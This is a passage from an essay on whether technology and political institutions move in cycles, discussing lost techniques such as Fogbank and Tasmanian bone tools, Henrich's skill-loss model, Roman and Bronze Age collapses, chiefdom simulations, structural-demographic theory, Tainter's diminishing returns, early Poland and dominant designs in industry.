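Gordon bases his forecast of stagnant American incomes on inequality, an ageing population, debt and weaker progress in education as well as on technology, so incomes could stagnate even if Mokyr is right about invention. Mokyr concedes that nobody knows whether the feedback between science and technology will eventually run into diminishing returns. He says only that the evidence for this so far isn't persuasive, but he was writing about the growth of knowledge in general and doesn't discuss the figures on research productivity.

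### Slowing down is not the same as cycling

A growth rate that rises for centuries and then levels off or falls is part of a cycle only if the slow phase helps bring on the next fast one, and none of these explanations includes a reason for that to happen. Slower growth doesn't make people have more children. In Jones's model, growth recovers if the number of researchers starts rising faster again, but nothing in the model makes a slowdown attract more researchers. Gordon describes a single great wave of invention with no successor.

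Mokyr's instruments could produce an upswing, since a new microscope might open a field in which discoveries are easy again. Research productivity may also rise within a field before it falls, as it did for cancer between 1975 and the mid-1980s. If such fields opened at irregular intervals, growth would speed up and slow down. But these swings would be due to chance rather than a cycle unless the exhaustion of old fields caused people to open new ones. According to theories of fifty-year waves, something like this does happen, because investors and inventors turn to new technologies when the old ones stop being profitable.

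## When techniques are lost

In a slowdown, people keep every technique they already had. To test whether the stock of technology ever falls, we need cases where people could once do something useful and later couldn't.

Sometimes nobody knows the technique any more. The Byzantine navy burned enemy ships with a liquid called Greek fire and kept the recipe secret, and no one today is sure what was in it.

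Sometimes the records of a technique survive, but nobody can reproduce it from them. American nuclear weapons contained a classified material code-named Fogbank, which a factory in Tennessee had stopped making by the end of the 1980s. When the government wanted more in the 2000s, almost everyone who had made it had left. Engineers rebuilt the process from the records, but the product failed. The old ingredients had contained an impurity that turned out to be essential, and the new process removed it.

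Sometimes people still know a technique but no longer find it worth using. Until 2003, Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, and the flight now takes about twice as long.

When a technique stops being profitable, its practitioners often stop training apprentices, and a generation or two later only written instructions remain, if any exist. So when archaeologists find that a tool disappeared, they usually can't tell whether people lost the skill or lost interest in it first. Replacing a technique with a better one doesn't count as a loss, because people can still do what the old one did.

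### Why a small population might lose skills

In Kremer's simplest equation for the population loop, a smaller population slows the growth of technology but never reverses it. Joseph Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) proposes a model in which technology can decline, because each generation learns its skills from the last and copies them imperfectly.

In the model, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. A typical learner falls short of that person by an amount *α*. The results also vary, by an amount that depends on *β*, so a few learners do better than their teacher through luck or experiment. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. On Henrich's assumptions, the best of *N* learners beats the typical one by about *β*(0.577 + ln *N*). Average skill therefore changes in each generation by

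Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *z* is average skill. The first term is what copying loses, and the second is what the best learners win back. The two are equal when the number of learners is

*N** = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

Above this number skill accumulates, and below it skill decays. The ratio *α*/*β* describes how hard a skill is to copy, and raising it by one multiplies the critical number by 2.7. Mesoudi, in *Model 9*, an online tutorial, compares a simple skill with a ratio of 7 and a complex one with a ratio of 9. If *β* is 1, the equation gives:

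| | Simple skill | Complex skill |
|---|---|---|
| Critical number of learners | 616 | 4,550 |
| Change per generation with 5,000 learners | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| Change per generation with 1,000 learners | +0.5 | −1.5 |

If the number of learners falls from 5,000 to 1,000, people keep getting better at the simple skill, though more slowly, while the complex skill decays until they give it up for something easier.

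In this equation, skill rises or falls forever, which Mesoudi calls unrealistic. He suggests making copying errors grow with skill. If they grow in proportion to skill, every population has a skill ceiling at which errors cancel out improvements. A fall from 5,000 learners to 1,000 then lowers the ceiling by only about 18%.

### What happened in Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania after the sea cut it off from Australia. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Men and women did different work, and children and old people were unlikely to take up a new skill, so Henrich estimates that any one skill had about 800 learners. Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool. Their neighbours 200 km to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

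But Henrich concedes that Tasmanians may never have developed some of the missing techniques, so not all of them were necessarily lost. Bone tools are the clearest loss. At Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Wear on similar tools suggests that people used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, which Tasmanians also lacked when Europeans met them. Meanwhile, stone tools became smaller and finer, which fits the model if making them was an easier skill than making bone tools.

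Fish bones also disappear from Tasmania's archaeological record about 3,800 years ago. Some archaeologists think the bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals and that Tasmanians had never fished. Henrich replies that seal bones still appear in later layers, while fish bones don't.

The anthropologist Dwight Read rejected the whole account. In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), he argued that Tasmanians had tools good enough for the tasks they faced. Skills take time to learn, so people drop them when they change how they get food or find another tool for the job, even if there are plenty of experts to copy.

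In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) objected that the skill lost in Tasmania was an easy one. This seems to me the most damaging objection in Tasmania's case.

 Bone points are the only artefact they accept that Tasmanians stopped making, and making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building bark canoes, which are harder to make. The model predicts the opposite order. (The two sides also disagree about the canoes. Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women often had to swim beside and pull.)

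Other archaeologists had attributed the changes to climate. One suggested that grease and ochre on the skin protect people from cold, wet weather better than clothes do, and another that seals and seabirds were a better source of food than fish. Henrich responded by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which lies ten degrees further south and has a similarly cold and windy coast. People there fished with nets and barbed spears, wore sewn capes and moccasins, and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process, so such tools can be useful on a cold coast. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and the Fuegians had contact with larger groups to the north. Henrich takes this as support for his model, but a single comparison can't rule out the effects of other differences between the two places.

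### Does population size matter elsewhere?

Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation for how complex a society's tools are. Only two supported population size. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) covered 40 groups of farmers and herders, and the other study covered fishing and farming peoples in Oceania. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that the risk of running out of food predicts hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population density does. The best evidence for Henrich's theory therefore comes from people who lived quite differently from the Tasmanians.

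Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that these studies measured the wrong population. The model depends on the number of people who learn from one another, which may be far larger than the size of one group. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory hard to test, because unmeasured contact with neighbours could explain away almost any negative result.

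The two sides also dispute how people learn. Vaesen and colleagues point out that children in small societies mostly learn from their parents, and that population size has no effect on skill if they learn only from their parents. Henrich had shown that if learners copy the best person only a fifth of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes a fifth as fast but the critical number stays the same. But his formula implies that children who copy their parents lose no skill on average. If they copied their parents as badly as they copy experts, only the fifth who copied the best person would do much to maintain the skill, and the critical number would be about five times as high.

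Experiments haven't settled the matter either. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger or better-connected groups built up more skill. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing one, two or four earlier ones. Over the generations, the planes flew further only when people saw one earlier plane, perhaps because several were too much to remember.

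Tasmania seems to show that an isolated population can lose a technique and not recover it for thousands of years. It's much less clear that the technique was lost because the population was too small to keep it.

### Rome and the Aegean

Large populations have lost techniques too. Two collapses left enough physical evidence to give rough dates for what disappeared and when it came back.

| Technique | Where and when it declined | Where it survived | When it recovered |
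|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale lead and silver smelting | Roman Europe, from 165 | Europe, on a smaller scale | From about 750 |
| Wheel-made pottery | Britain, fifth century | Gaul and the Mediterranean | Slow wheels by the early eighth century, fast ones in the ninth |
| Building in mortared stone | Britain, fifth century | Gaul, Italy and the eastern empire | Seventh century |
| Writing | Greece, about 1200 BC | Egypt, the Near East and Cyprus | Eighth century BC |

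The evidence for smelting comes from Greenland, where some of the lead released by Roman smelters fell with the snow. In *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars*, McConnell, Wilson and colleagues (2018) measured this lead in layers of ice that they could date to within a year or two. Emissions at the height of the empire were nearly four times those of the Republic's last decades. They plunged when the Antonine plague arrived in 165, three centuries before the last western emperor fell, and stayed low for more than 500 years.

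This doesn't mean that Europeans forgot how to smelt silver. Emissions also fell during the wars of the late Republic and recovered afterwards, presumably without miners losing their skills. The plague killed both miners and customers. The location of smelting matters too, because lead from some German mines was up to five times as likely to reach Greenland as lead from southern Spain.

Peat bogs also preserve lead from the air. *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* (Delile, Dendievel and colleagues, 2026) compared the lead in 19 European peat records with the lead in known ores. Its index of mining fell in late antiquity and the early Middle Ages and rose again after about 1000. But in one bog in central France, the index was higher in the early Middle Ages than under Rome. The index counts matches with ores rather than tonnes of metal, so it is only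 a rough guide, but it suggests the decline wasn't the same everywhere.

Pots and buildings are better evidence of skill. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins describes how both became much simpler across most of the West, and most of all in Britain, where potters stopped using the wheel and builders stopped using mortar and brick. When the abbot Benedict Biscop wanted a stone church at Monkwearmouth in the 670s, he brought masons from Gaul, and then glassmakers, who taught their craft to the English.

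Roman concrete fell out of use even though written instructions for it survived. The Pantheon in Rome, finished in the 120s, has a concrete dome 43 metres across, and nobody built another dome of comparable size until the fifteenth century, when builders in Florence used brick. The Roman architect Vitruvius had described how to make mortar with volcanic ash, and medieval scribes copied his book. A shortage of rich customers and ash probably held builders back more than a lack of instructions did.

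Other techniques spread while these declined. England had about 6,000 watermills by 1086, far more than anyone has found evidence for in Roman Britain. The anthropologist Doug Jones notes in *Barbarigenesis and the collapse of complex societies* (2021) that over Europe's first millennium the most developed regions declined while the least developed advanced. An average for the whole continent would hide both changes.

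In Greece, the lost technique was writing. Officials in the palaces of Crete and the mainland used a script called Linear B, with about 90 signs for syllables and many more for goods such as wine and wool. Their clay tablets survive because the fires that destroyed the palaces baked them. Nearly all are administrative records, and scholars who compared the handwriting found only dozens of writers at each of the largest palaces. When the palaces fell around 1200 BC, those writers lost their employers, and nobody else seems to have had a use for the script.

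After Linear B fell out of use, Greeks went without writing for about four centuries, then adapted the Phoenician alphabet. No one could read Linear B again until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952. But the alphabet was better because it had only about two dozen letters and was easier to learn, and Greeks soon used it for poetry and jokes as well as accounts. Ironworking also spread through Greece during the centuries without writing, so technology declined in some respects while it advanced in others.

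### Does connection prevent loss?

Britain and Greece both recovered by learning from people elsewhere. Tasmanians couldn't do this, because they had no contact with anyone who still made the missing tools.

Connection also helps prevent losses. Suppose five islands have 1,000 learners each. In isolation, each island is below the critical number of 4,550 for the complex skill, so all five lose it. If their people learn from one another, they form a single group of 5,000 and keep it. Connected populations can also combine what they invented separately, as in the migration model in *Greater than the sum of its parts* (2017).

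But if the islands only trade, one may make the tool for all five, and the other four will stop learning how to make it. The specialists may become very good with the extra practice, but there are fewer of them and they all live in one place.

A technique is much more likely to disappear everywhere if regions can lose it together. Suppose ten regions each have a 10% chance of losing a technique in a given century. If the losses are independent, the chance that all ten lose it is one in ten billion. If there is also a 1% chance of a disaster that wipes out the technique in all ten at once, the chance of losing it everywhere rises to about 1%, which is 100 million times as high. If nine of the regions rely on the tenth to practise the technique for them, the chance is 10% even without such a disaster, the same as for a single region.

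The most advanced computer chips depend on very few suppliers. Chipmakers print the finest patterns on them with machines that produce extreme ultraviolet light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells these machines. It gets the mirrors from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the chips.

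If ASML's factories burned down, chipmakers could run their existing machines until they needed parts that nobody could supply, or use an older kind of machine that Nikon and Canon also make. People would still have computers, but they would lose the best way of making them, at least for a while. The drawings would probably survive, but the Fogbank engineers also had records, and those weren't enough. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced the right light but hadn't yet made a working chip. So even people who know the technique well may need years to reproduce it.

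### Where the stock keeps rising and where it doesn't

A single region can clearly lose important technologies, and recovering them can take centuries. But it's hard to name a widely used technique that disappeared everywhere and left people unable to do what it did. The techniques that were lost everywhere, such as those for making Greek fire and (for a few years) Fogbank, were secrets that few people ever knew.

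This record probably understates losses, because a technique that vanished without leaving objects or writing behind wouldn't appear in it. Losses may have been common when everyone lived in small, scattered groups, each with its own techniques and few neighbours to relearn them from. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009) argue in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* that large populations are less likely to lose techniques by chance.

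Today the world is very unlikely to lose pottery or writing, because millions of people in many countries practise them independently. It could much more easily lose its newest techniques, because often only a few firms have mastered them.

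## Why political institutions alternate between centralised and decentralised forms

The palace states of Bronze Age Greece and the western Roman Empire both fell, but large states later formed in both regions. Egypt was united for most of the third millennium BC, then divided between rival rulers for over a century. It then reunited, and by about 650 BC it had split up and reunited twice more. Such an alternation between unity and division is a cycle only if each condition helps to cause the other, and many theories explain only one of these two effects.

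### Provinces that learn to rule themselves

Joyce Marcus, an archaeologist of ancient Mexico, proposed a "dynamic model" of early states. She first applied it to the Maya, then extended it to the Andes and Mesopotamia in a chapter of Feinman and Marcus's *Archaic States* (1998).

In her model, several chiefdoms compete until one subdues the others and becomes a state. It then expands into regions whose people have no state of their own and can't put up much resistance. The nobles in these new provinces gain experience of administration and war, and some eventually become strong enough to break away. This leaves several small states, one of which may later conquer the rest.

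The model explains why early states often controlled the most territory near the beginning of their history, when their neighbours were weakest. It also separates the size of a state from the prosperity of its capital. The Zapotec state at Monte Albán, in southern Mexico, had reached its largest size by about AD 200, but the city's population peaked several centuries later.

Marcus explains why states break up better than why they reunite. Competition between small states can lead one to conquer the others, but it can also produce a balance of power that lasts a very long time. The dates when each state was largest are also approximate, because archaeologists have to use pottery, buildings and monuments to infer how far it extended.

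### A simulation of chiefdoms

Gavrilets and colleagues wrote precise rules for both halves and ran them on a computer. Their model starts with 37, 61 or 91 independent villages on a hexagonal grid. Some villages have better land than others. After that, four things can happen:

1. **Tribute.** Each subordinate village gives its superior 10% to 30% of its resources, including any tribute from below. A village can directly control only five to seven others, so a growing polity has to add levels.
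2. **Conquest.** Each year, every chief considers attacking the weakest neighbouring polity. An attack is more likely if it will probably succeed, will cost little, and comes after a period of peace. The attacker takes villages until the defenders repel it or lose their chief village.
3. **Secession.** Each village directly under a chief considers leaving and taking its own subordinates with it. If it leaves, the chief immediately tries to force it back.
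4. **Succession.** Chiefs rule for 5, 10 or 20 years on average. When a paramount chief dies, a random number of subordinate villages leave without a fight.

The chance that polity *i* wins a fight against polity *j* is

*P* = *F*ᵢ^*α*/(*F*ᵢ^*α* + *F*ⱼ^*α*)

where *F* is the total wealth available to the chief village and *α* describes how far wealth decides wars. If one side is twice as rich, it wins two times out of three when *α* is 1 and four times out of five when *α* is 2.

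Growth makes rebellion easier by giving potential rebels more resources. Suppose that every village produces 1 unit, tribute is 20%, and each superior has six direct subordinates. In a polity of seven villages, a rebel has only the unit it produces. In a polity of 43 villages, each direct subordinate of the top village also receives tribute from six villages, and it keeps that tribute when it leaves.

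| Size of polity | Rebel's wealth | Chief's wealth without the rebel | Rebel's chance if *α* = 1 | Rebel's chance if *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 villages | 1.0 | 2.0 | 33% | 20% |
| 43 villages | 2.2 | 3.2 | 41% | 32% |

The larger polity has six times as many villages, but its chief is only 60% richer when the fighting starts, because most of the wealth stays with the subchiefs.

Gavrilets and colleagues ran the model for 1,000 years with each combination of settings. They followed chiefdoms that had at least ten villages and two levels above the ordinary village. On average, the ten most significant of these lasted less than 55 years when *α* was 1 and less than 68 years when it was 2. When *α* was 2, one polity occasionally conquered the whole grid, but only temporarily.

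The average length of a chief's rule accounted for 56% of the variation in how long large chiefdoms lasted, and the effect of wealth (*α*) for another 20%. Tribute accounted for 9% and the number of villages a superior could control for 1%. These shares depend partly on the ranges tested. The longest average rule was four times the shortest, while the number of villages a superior could control varied only from five to seven. Still, it makes sense that a chiefdom that faces a succession every five years breaks up sooner than one that faces it every twenty.

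Collapse also leaves small polities for others to conquer, so this is a true cycle, but its timing is random. A chiefdom may last ten years or two hundred, so we can't use its age alone to predict when it will fall.

Gavrilets and colleagues compare their results with the Mississippian chiefdoms of the south-eastern United States, whose people built large earthen mounds. In northern Georgia, as many as 47 chiefdoms rose and fell in 27 places, and most mound centres were used for no more than 75 to 100 years. In a wider sample of mounds from across the south-east, the average was 183 years. These figures agree only loosely with the model. Archaeologists can't date these phases much more finely than 75 years, so they could hardly have detected a chiefdom that lasted 55. Also, a "year" in the model is the time between a chief's decisions about war.

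Other models produce a more regular cycle. In *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability in a Model for the Collapse of Historical States*, Lawson and Oak (2014) treat a state as a group of factions that pool their resources and divide them according to political power. Richer factions gain power, so the shares become more unequal. A faction that refuses to take part loses resources but gains power, and leaves less in the pool for everyone else. Once enough factions are discontented, one refusal can set off a cascade of others. The resulting conflict spreads power more evenly until cooperation is worthwhile again, and then power starts to concentrate.

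In the basic version of this model, collapses come at predictable intervals, though some settings add enough noise to make them irregular. The model also implies that a state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak give examples such as the empire of Alexander the Great, which fell apart after he died in 323 BC. But they concede that they chose their examples selectively. Also, any state that collapses suddenly must have been fairly strong just beforehand, whatever the cause.

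### Too many people, too many nobles and an empty treasury

Peter Turchin, who co-authored the chiefdom simulation, also studies a slower mechanism in large farming states, described by structural-demographic theory. The sociologist Jack Goldstone developed the theory to explain revolts and revolutions in early modern England, France, Turkey and China, and Turchin made it mathematical in *Historical Dynamics* (2003).

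The theory starts with a strong state that keeps the peace, so the population grows. Eventually there are more workers than the land needs. Wages fall and rents rise, hurting peasants and enriching landowners. The landowning elite therefore grows too, and more of its sons want positions in the government, army and church. If claimants and positions start out equal in number, but claimants increase by 1.5% a year and positions by 0.5%, there will be two claimants for every position after 70 years. Those left without positions form rival factions and can recruit followers among the poor.

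Meanwhile, the state spends more on soldiers and on salaries for the elite, while impoverished peasants can pay less tax. When it runs out of money, it can't pay its army, and civil war breaks out. Turchin's later work multiplies the three pressures together to get an index of political stress:

stress = popular discontent × competition within the elite × fiscal weakness

Stress more than triples if all three factors rise by half, but it rises only by half if just one of them does. Poor harvests are therefore less dangerous alone than when the king is also bankrupt and there are too many nobles.

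War, disease and hunger then reduce the population, and the elite shrinks as its members kill one another or lose their estates. Wages recover, and competition for positions eases. A new ruler can then rebuild the state. The whole sequence, called a secular cycle, takes two to three centuries.

The delays make each correction go too far. The elite keeps growing after wages have started to fall, and civil wars continue long after the population has dropped, because feuds and private armies persist even when there is enough land again. If hardship immediately lowered birth rates and the number of nobles, society could settle at a stable size.

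Turchin also draws on Ibn Khaldun, a fourteenth-century North African historian who observed that desert tribes conquered rich cities, founded dynasties and lost power after about three generations. Ibn Khaldun attributed their success to *asabiya*, or group solidarity, which people develop when they must rely on one another to survive. Their descendants grow up in luxury and lose this solidarity, and a new tribe replaces them. Brooks Adams also believed that outsiders revive exhausted civilisations, but Ibn Khaldun gave a better reason for their strength. Turchin uses solidarity to explain why empires rise and fall. He also expects cycles of only about a century where elite men have several wives, because such elites multiply faster.

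The evidence for structural-demographic theory is weaker than the number of publications suggests. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026) reviews work in cliodynamics, the field Turchin founded, which tries to test mathematical theories of history. Of the 35 works mainly about structural-demographic theory, 16 apply it to particular cases, but only two set out to test it. Most of the applications report that the theory fits without saying what a poor fit would have looked like.

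One of the two tests, on industrialised societies, found conditions that limit how far the theory applies to them. In the other, Turchin and a colleague checked his 2010 forecast of growing instability in the United States and western Europe. Demonstrations and riots increased over the following decade. That supports the theory, but plenty of other theories could have predicted more unrest after a financial crisis, and one decade can't confirm a two-century cycle.

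Another finding in the review seems more damaging to the idea of a cycle. A study of 168 historical crises found that their consequences were largely unrelated to one another and that there was no typical crisis. In the theory, the next phase starts only if a crisis reduces the population or the elite by enough. If only some crises do this, the sequence can stop at any point.

The record is also short. *Secular Cycles* (2009), by Turchin and the historian Sergey Nefedov, covers only two cycles in each of four countries. The plague that ended medieval England's growth came from abroad. Hunger may have made people more likely to die of it, but crowding in England didn't determine when it arrived.

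### When complexity stops paying

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter offered an explanation that doesn't depend on population growth or rebellious nobles. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, specialists, soldiers and rules, all of which take resources to maintain. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less and less for the same resources, much as Bloom and colleagues found for research.

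Suppose each level of administration costs 10 units a year:

| Levels | Total benefit | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 48 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 | 58 | 30 | 28 |
| 4 | 62 | 40 | 22 |

With four levels, people pay more for a little extra security and are worse off than they were with two. The state has also used up the surplus it could have spent on an emergency. A collapse may then leave many taxpayers better off.

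Rome was one of Tainter's main examples. Early conquests paid for themselves, and after seizing the Macedonian treasury in 167 BC, the Romans stopped taxing their own citizens in Italy. Once they had conquered their rich neighbours, they had to pay for the army and administration out of each year's harvest. Emperors covered the shortfall by putting less silver in the coins. By about AD 270, the main silver coin contained less than 5% silver.

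But the table only explains why a state would remove the fourth level, not why it would lose all four. Tainter argues that a state can't simplify while it has strong rivals, because they would conquer it. It has to keep supporting every level until it falls to a rival or, if its rivals are equally exhausted, collapses along with them. This plausibly explains why a state can't cut its army, but it is less convincing for priests and palaces.

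Tainter's theory could also explain why states form again, because after a collapse the first level of administration once more brings benefits far greater than the resources it uses. But he was mainly trying to explain collapse, and his theory doesn't predict how long recovery should take. *Complexity, Diminishing Marginal Returns, and Serial Mesopotamian Fragmentation* tested the theory on Mesopotamia, which broke up repeatedly. The study found support for it, and also examined invasions, worsening climate and collapses in trade, all of which recurred at irregular intervals. No records measure the benefits of ancient bureaucracies, so any test of diminishing returns has to use indirect evidence.

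### The first Polish state

Unlike Tainter's collapsing states, which have too much administration, the first Polish state seems to have had too little. *Unbalanced social–ecological acceleration led to state formation failure in early medieval Poland* (Izdebski, Czerwiński and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs its history from chronicles, coins, remains of forts, and pollen from lake and peat deposits.

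Around 900, what is now Greater Poland had small settlements and a few forts. Within about a century, the Piast dynasty expanded its territory from roughly 30,000 to 400,000 square kilometres. A traveller in the 960s reported that the Piast ruler had 3,000 armoured warriors and paid them in silver. Near Lake Lednica, one of the centres of power, the number of settlements almost tripled within a few decades, while farmers cleared forest and planted more grain. Births alone couldn't account for so many new settlements, so the Piasts probably moved conquered people there by force.

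Izdebski and colleagues think the slave trade paid for much of the expansion. Archaeologists and others have found over 80,000 imported silver coins in about 200 hoards in the region, and Muslim writers linked the export of such coins to buying slaves. The Piasts could use silver to pay warriors, who captured more people to sell or settle on the land, which paid for more warriors. No local texts from the time confirm this, so the argument depends on coins, forts and what foreigners wrote.

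The collapse came in the 1030s. The army suffered defeats, the lower classes may have revolted, and in 1039 a Czech duke plundered the country and carried off many of its people. Pollen from the lake shows that grain farming declined around 1040, give or take 23 years. Farming didn't return to its late tenth-century level until the fourteenth century.

Population pressure is an unlikely cause, because the core had so few people that its rulers had to bring in more. Izdebski and colleagues also rule out climate and instead blame a shortage of connections. The Piasts built forts and founded bishoprics, but had no established way of winning over local elites and no administration able to manage such a large territory. This fits Marcus's point that early states expand furthest when they are young, except that the Piasts were also fighting strong neighbours such as Germany.

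This explanation is a little too convenient, since one can say of almost any fallen state that it lacked the institutions to hold together. Comparison with Hungary and the Czech lands, where rulers made better use of the cult of royal saints, gives it some support. But the evidence can't show whether revolt, invasion or overexpansion contributed most to the collapse.

The dynasty survived in Kraków and regained Greater Poland some decades later. Many settlements had survived too, so the second state didn't have to rebuild everything. This collapse removed the rulers and their armies much more thoroughly than it destroyed what people had built.

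### Companies that reorganise back and forth

Companies alternate too, and their managers do it on purpose. *Being Efficiently Fickle* (Jackson Nickerson and Todd Zenger, 2002) explains why. A decentralised company lets each division make its own decisions, so people respond quickly to customers and try new things. But divisions also duplicate work and sell products that don't fit together. Managers centralise to fix this, but over time people stop taking initiative and wait for head office, so managers decentralise again.

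Nickerson and Zenger argue that managers have to choose between distinct structures rather than blend them. Either a division head answers for the division's profits or someone else does, and half-measures tend to give people conflicting instructions. Habits and friendships, however, change gradually. Just after a company centralises, people still have the initiative they learned when it was decentralised, so for a while the company gets some of the benefits of both structures.

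Suppose we measure how independently a company's divisions behave on a scale from 0 to 1, and the company does best at 0.5. Each year, behaviour moves 20% of the way towards 1 under a decentralised structure, or towards 0 under a centralised one. If managers switch structures whenever behaviour reaches 0.3 or 0.7, they reorganise about every four years and behaviour stays near the best level. If they never switch, behaviour ends up close to 0 or 1.

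This alternation is a true cycle, much more regular than the rise and fall of chiefdoms, and it doesn't require anyone to make a mistake. Nickerson and Zenger's main example is Hewlett-Packard, which switched between centralised and decentralised structures several times in the 1980s and 1990s. But one company is weak evidence, and there are less flattering explanations. New chief executives like to make visible changes, and consultants can sell a reorganisation to a company with either structure. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know whether companies that alternate do better than similar companies that don't.

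A chief executive who decentralises a company can recentralise it later, but in a state usually nobody has the authority to reverse the change. A king who gives away provinces, for example, may have to fight to recover them.

### The trend in political complexity

Institutions have also changed in one direction over the long run. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* (Currie, Campenni et al., 2021) reports that increases in political complexity, such as the number of levels of authority and of specialised government roles, are more common than decreases.

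Some of their evidence comes from island Southeast Asia and the Pacific, where researchers used the family tree of local languages to infer how earlier societies were organised. These societies tended to add levels of authority one at a time, as if each level depended on the one before, but they could also lose levels. The rest of the evidence comes from Seshat, the databank of historical societies that Turchin and colleagues used to study military technology.

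More increases than decreases don't necessarily mean that anything favours complexity. Imagine 100 independent villages with no levels of authority above them. In each period, every society has an equal chance of gaining or losing a level, except that those with none can't lose any. After four periods, the average result is:

| Levels of authority | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of societies | 38 | 25 | 25 | 6 | 6 |

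The societies' average level has risen from 0 to about 1.2, with 200 increases and about 81 decreases. This happened only because the societies started at the bottom. Biologists call this kind of rise a passive trend. In a driven trend, something pushes societies upward from any level.

To tell the two apart, Currie and colleagues looked at the most common level of complexity. In the imaginary case, this level stays at zero. In the Seshat data, it rose over the millennia, and small, simple societies became less common, which suggests a driven trend. War is one possible cause, because larger and better organised groups tend to conquer smaller ones. Another is that people need time to develop institutions that work on a large scale. Regions that have farmed for longer also tend to have had large societies for longer.

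Specialised officials may be one such institution. *Territorial expansion and primary state formation* (Spencer, 2010) links the first bureaucracies to conquest. A ruler who controls distant territory has to delegate, but a subordinate with full powers can rebel. The ruler can reduce this risk by putting different people in charge of taxes, soldiers and land, since a tax collector without an army would struggle to found his own state. Gavrilets and colleagues deliberately left such specialisation out of their simulation, which is one reason its large polities break up so easily.

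Writing and money may also have helped. Shin, Price and colleagues analysed 285 polities from the Seshat database in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (2020). On average, polities first grew in population and territory, then improved their writing, records and money, and then grew further. Shin and colleagues suggest that societies that grow without improving their records may be especially likely to collapse, but the database is too small to test this. If they are right, part of the trend in institutions depends on a trend in technology.

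The Seshat evidence has two weaknesses. It usually describes each region once a century, so it may miss a chiefdom that rose and fell in 60 years. Missing data can also mislead. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos recount that researchers retracted a 2019 paper on religion based on Seshat after critics showed that it had treated missing evidence about gods as evidence that people didn't believe in them. The trend in complexity is probably safer, because population and levels of government leave clearer traces than beliefs do, but it still depends on how the data are coded.

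*Comparing World-Systems* describes a cycle of centralisation and decentralisation in every hierarchical system of states and chiefdoms, alongside a long-term trend towards fewer, larger polities. It counts an "upsweep" whenever a new polity is at least a third larger than the average of the previous three peaks. If those peaks were 90,000, 100,000 and 110,000 square kilometres, the new polity would need to cover about 133,000. Empires can therefore keep collapsing while the size of the largest ones rises over the long term.

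Even this trend can reverse for a time. The European colonial empires broke up during the twentieth century, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today. Most of the new countries are smaller than the empires they left, but they kept ministries, courts and written laws, so polities can shrink without returning to simpler government.

Complexity is also different from centralisation. Germany has federal, state, district and local governments, but its federal government makes fewer of the decisions than the national government of a more centralised country with the same number of levels. A society can therefore add levels of government for centuries while power moves back and forth between them.

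## Waves within technology

Technology, like political complexity, may grow over the long run while its pace, or the number of people who control it, rises and falls. Researchers have described such waves in single industries, in whole economies, and in computing and communications.

### Breakthroughs and dominant designs

The management researchers Anderson and Tushman described the best-known cycle for single industries in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990). It starts with a breakthrough, such as the rotary kiln in cement-making. Firms then bring out competing versions of the new technology during an "era of ferment", until the industry settles on one version, the dominant design. Firms make small improvements to that design until the next breakthrough.

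They tested this on the cement industry from 1888 to 1980, the glass industry from 1893 to 1980, and the makers of minicomputers (smaller, cheaper machines than mainframes) from 1958 to 1982. Where patents didn't matter much, a single standard generally emerged after a breakthrough. The standard was never the breakthrough in its original form, and it performed worse than the best technology available at the time. Sales always peaked after the industry settled on a standard, but most of the technical progress came earlier, in the eras of ferment.

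So the pace of improvement goes up and down in these industries. It's less clear that this is a cycle, because the model doesn't explain why small improvements should lead to another breakthrough. The economist Carlota Perez (2009) suggests a reason in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*. She argues that as firms use up the possibilities of a design, further research on it brings lower returns, which encourages them to try something else. But she thinks change is fastest after a dominant design appears, while Anderson and Tushman found most progress before it. Both could be right, since her curve shows how fully people have developed and adopted a technology, while their finding is about technical performance.

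Some industries don't fit this pattern. In *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, Murmann and Frenken (2006) reviewed the evidence and found that one type of aircraft was dominant only from 1933 to 1942, and one type of motorcycle only from 1937 to 1949. Variety then increased as people used these machines for more purposes. Researchers also disagree about whether to look for a dominant design in the whole product or in its parts. Hard disk makers, for example, kept the same sealed design while shrinking the disks from 14 inches to 2.5, which could count as either a long period of stability or a series of upheavals.

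### How waves can add up to acceleration

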